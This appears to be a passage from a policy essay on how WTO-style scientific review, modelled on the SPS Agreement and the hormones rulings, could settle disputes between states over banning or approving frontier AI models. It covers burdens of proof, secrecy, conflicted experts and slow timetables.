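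State A would probably win if its report described the uncertainty candidly, even if it could not show that State B's scientists were wrong. A competing study alone would not win the case for State B. If the trial produced too little evidence for a full assessment, State A could impose a provisional block under a clause like Article 5.7 while it ran a larger trial.

State A might also avoid the test by calling the block a national security measure. Trade agreements differ in how far they allow this. Meltzer pointed out that the exception for restrictions on data flows in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement, is modelled on a WTO security exception, which gives governments much broader discretion. A similar clause in an AI agreement would limit review most in the most serious cases.

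### Decisions that are too lax

In the hypothetical case, State A has to defend its caution. The more worrying dispute may be the reverse, in which State B approves a dangerous model and State A wants the approval reviewed. The SPS Agreement does not help with this, because a government can admit all food imports without violating it. Hoekman and Trachtman (2010), in *Continued Suspense*, an analysis of the 2008 hormones ruling, concluded that the agreement's primary purpose is to discipline discriminatory regulation, "and not the level of protection".

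This makes sense for beef, since the people who eat it mostly live in the country that approved it. It makes much less sense for a model that anyone can use over the internet. As Trager and colleagues noted, people could release AI-designed biological agents far from where the agents were designed. One state would then be living with a risk that another had chosen.

An AI agreement could deal with this by setting a minimum duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that one already exists, because the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. This argument depends on the precautionary principle being a general principle of international law, a question the Appellate Body declined to decide in 1998. Even if the argument is right, the duty is too general for reviewers to use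 in judging whether a government has tested a particular model well enough. They would need a more specific duty, which could, for example, require governments to test whether models above a certain size can help with biological weapons, and to forbid the release of any model above an agreed level of risk.

With such a duty in place, reviewers could apply the 2008 test to approvals as well as bans. They would ask whether State B's evidence of safety justified release. However, governments would have to give up some of the freedom that makes the SPS Agreement acceptable to them, because they could still be stricter than the minimum but no longer laxer. Negotiators would have to agree on that minimum and should not leave the choice to the reviewers.

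The burden of proof would need to change too. Under WTO rules the complainant must make its case first, and the EU lost several points in the sandeel case because of a similar burden. State A would be worse off, since State B and the developer hold most of the evidence about the model. Scholefield and colleagues described a related disagreement about domestic regulation. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed an AI treaty, want developers to provide affirmative evidence that their models are safe. For a complaint about lax approval, Miotti and Wasil's rule seems more workable, because it puts the burden on the side with access to the model.

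### Opposite findings that both pass

The Appellate Body lets a government rely on a respectable minority of scientists. If State A follows the minority on an AI model's risk and State B follows the majority, both decisions could pass review, and the reviewers would not have determined how risky the model is. Differences between national rules could make this common. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* that one country may classify a system as low risk while another classifies it as high risk.

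In food trade, each country keeps its own policy, and review removes only the policies that lack a scientific basis. That outcome is acceptable, and arguably the purpose of the rule. The same approach could work for AI services that a government can block at its border. It fails when one country's approval exposes every country, for instance when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and anyone can copy them.

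One remedy is for governments to agree on a tie-breaking rule in advance. If both findings pass the test, the stricter one could prevail for irreversible releases, while each country decides for itself about other releases. This would give any cautious government with competent scientists a veto over some foreign releases, and the countries with leading AI companies would surely resist it. The EU avoids the problem by letting the Commission decide for everyone, but its members had already agreed to follow the same law.

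Better shared evidence would also reduce the number of conflicts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argued that evaluations could provide independent evidence where governments disagree about the dangers of frontier AI. A standing scientific body could supply some of this evidence, much as Codex does for food. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI released its first assessment in July 2026 (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). For extreme risks, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* favours a separate organisation that would publish on shorter timelines. In the hypothetical case, such a body could properly combine the two trials, and both governments would then have to take account of the result.

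### Young methods and secret evidence

A reviewer can check whether a study meets the standards of its field only if the field has standards. Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers generally regard AI evaluation as an immature science. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can substantially alter a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous capability. They quoted the UK's AI Security Institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. The EU has had similar trouble, and the final text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lists the late preparation of technical standards among the reasons for amending the AI Act.

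The immaturity of AI testing weakens the check on legitimacy, since almost any competent-looking evaluation might pass it. It weakens the check on reasoning less, because reviewers can see that a sample is too small or that a conclusion goes further than the data even if specialists disagree about the best way to test a model. It also makes provisional measures more useful, provided the agreement sets a date for review. Otherwise, a government could leave a temporary ban in place for years by saying that the science was still unsettled.

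Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because reviewers cannot check reasoning they are not allowed to see. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, described the situation in the United States in August 2026. A presidential order in June had set up a voluntary framework for developers to give a group led by the National Security Agency up to 30 days' access to new models before release. The White House said it would keep the framework secret. In the preceding weeks, an export-control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and the government had reportedly told its AI testing centre to stop publishing assessments. A foreign government that wanted to challenge a decision made this way would have no document to review.

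Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full report on how a model helps with biological weapons could help someone build one. But governments can often separate the reasons for a decision from the dangerous details. De Mooy pointed out that US export controls have for decades used published thresholds while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She proposed giving developers a written explanation of the evidence, reasoning and standard behind each decision, with narrow redactions for national security, and a right of appeal to another authority. International reviewers would need much the same document. An agreement could let a few reviewers with security clearance read the full, unredacted file.

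Commercial secrets should be easier to handle. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories already give independent outside evaluators free access to their models and the models' chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers). An agreement should also deal with governments that withhold studies, as the United States and Canada did over MGA. It could let reviewers assume that evidence a government withholds without good reason would have hurt its case.

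Reviewing national files carries less risk of exposing AI companies' technology than international inspection does, because a reviewer who reads an evaluation report does not need a copy of the model. Trager and colleagues kept national regulators in charge partly because they worried that states might use a monitoring body to get at the technology of leading AI companies.

### Conflicted experts and slow disputes

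In its 2008 hormones ruling, the Appellate Body also faulted the panel for consulting experts who had helped to write the international safety assessments that Europe was contesting. Reviewers of AI risk decisions would have the same difficulty with experts who have worked for AI developers. The pool of specialists is small, and industry employs many of them. Trager and colleagues' proposal, for example, has two Microsoft employees among its twelve authors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists capture by industry among the dangers for any AI governance institution.

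Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave reviewers without some of the people who understand the models best. A more realistic rule would require experts to disclose their industry ties and bar them from cases about a current or recent employer or its direct competitors. Consulting several experts individually, as the hormones panel did, also makes it easier to notice when one expert's view differs from the others'. Conflicts of interest matter somewhat less under the 2008 test than in a fresh risk assessment, because the experts explain the government's reasoning and do not decide whether the model is safe.

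The slow timetable is harder to fix. The first hormones case took 21 months from the American panel to the final ruling. AI developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a ruling that slow would concern a model that hardly anyone still used. Even the EU's six months is long compared with that release cycle, and the American shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days.

Delay also affects the two kinds of dispute differently, because a WTO member can keep its measure in force while a case is running. Sales are lost if the measure is a ban, whereas an approval lets people go on using a dangerous model, and no ruling can recall the weights once the developer has published them. An agreement could require governments to give notice of such releases and to wait a few weeks if another country objects with evidence. Rivals would be tempted to abuse this, so the objector should have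 to meet a standard of evidence too.

Reviewers could save time by ruling on a government's method of evaluating models as well as on the model in dispute. A flawed method, like Australia's in the apples case, also spoils the next analysis that uses it. Similarly, a ruling that State A's trials are too small, or that State A has no defensible definition of "serious help", would still be useful when State A tested the model's successors. Regular checks of each country's methods, as in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, would catch some of these faults before a dispute began.
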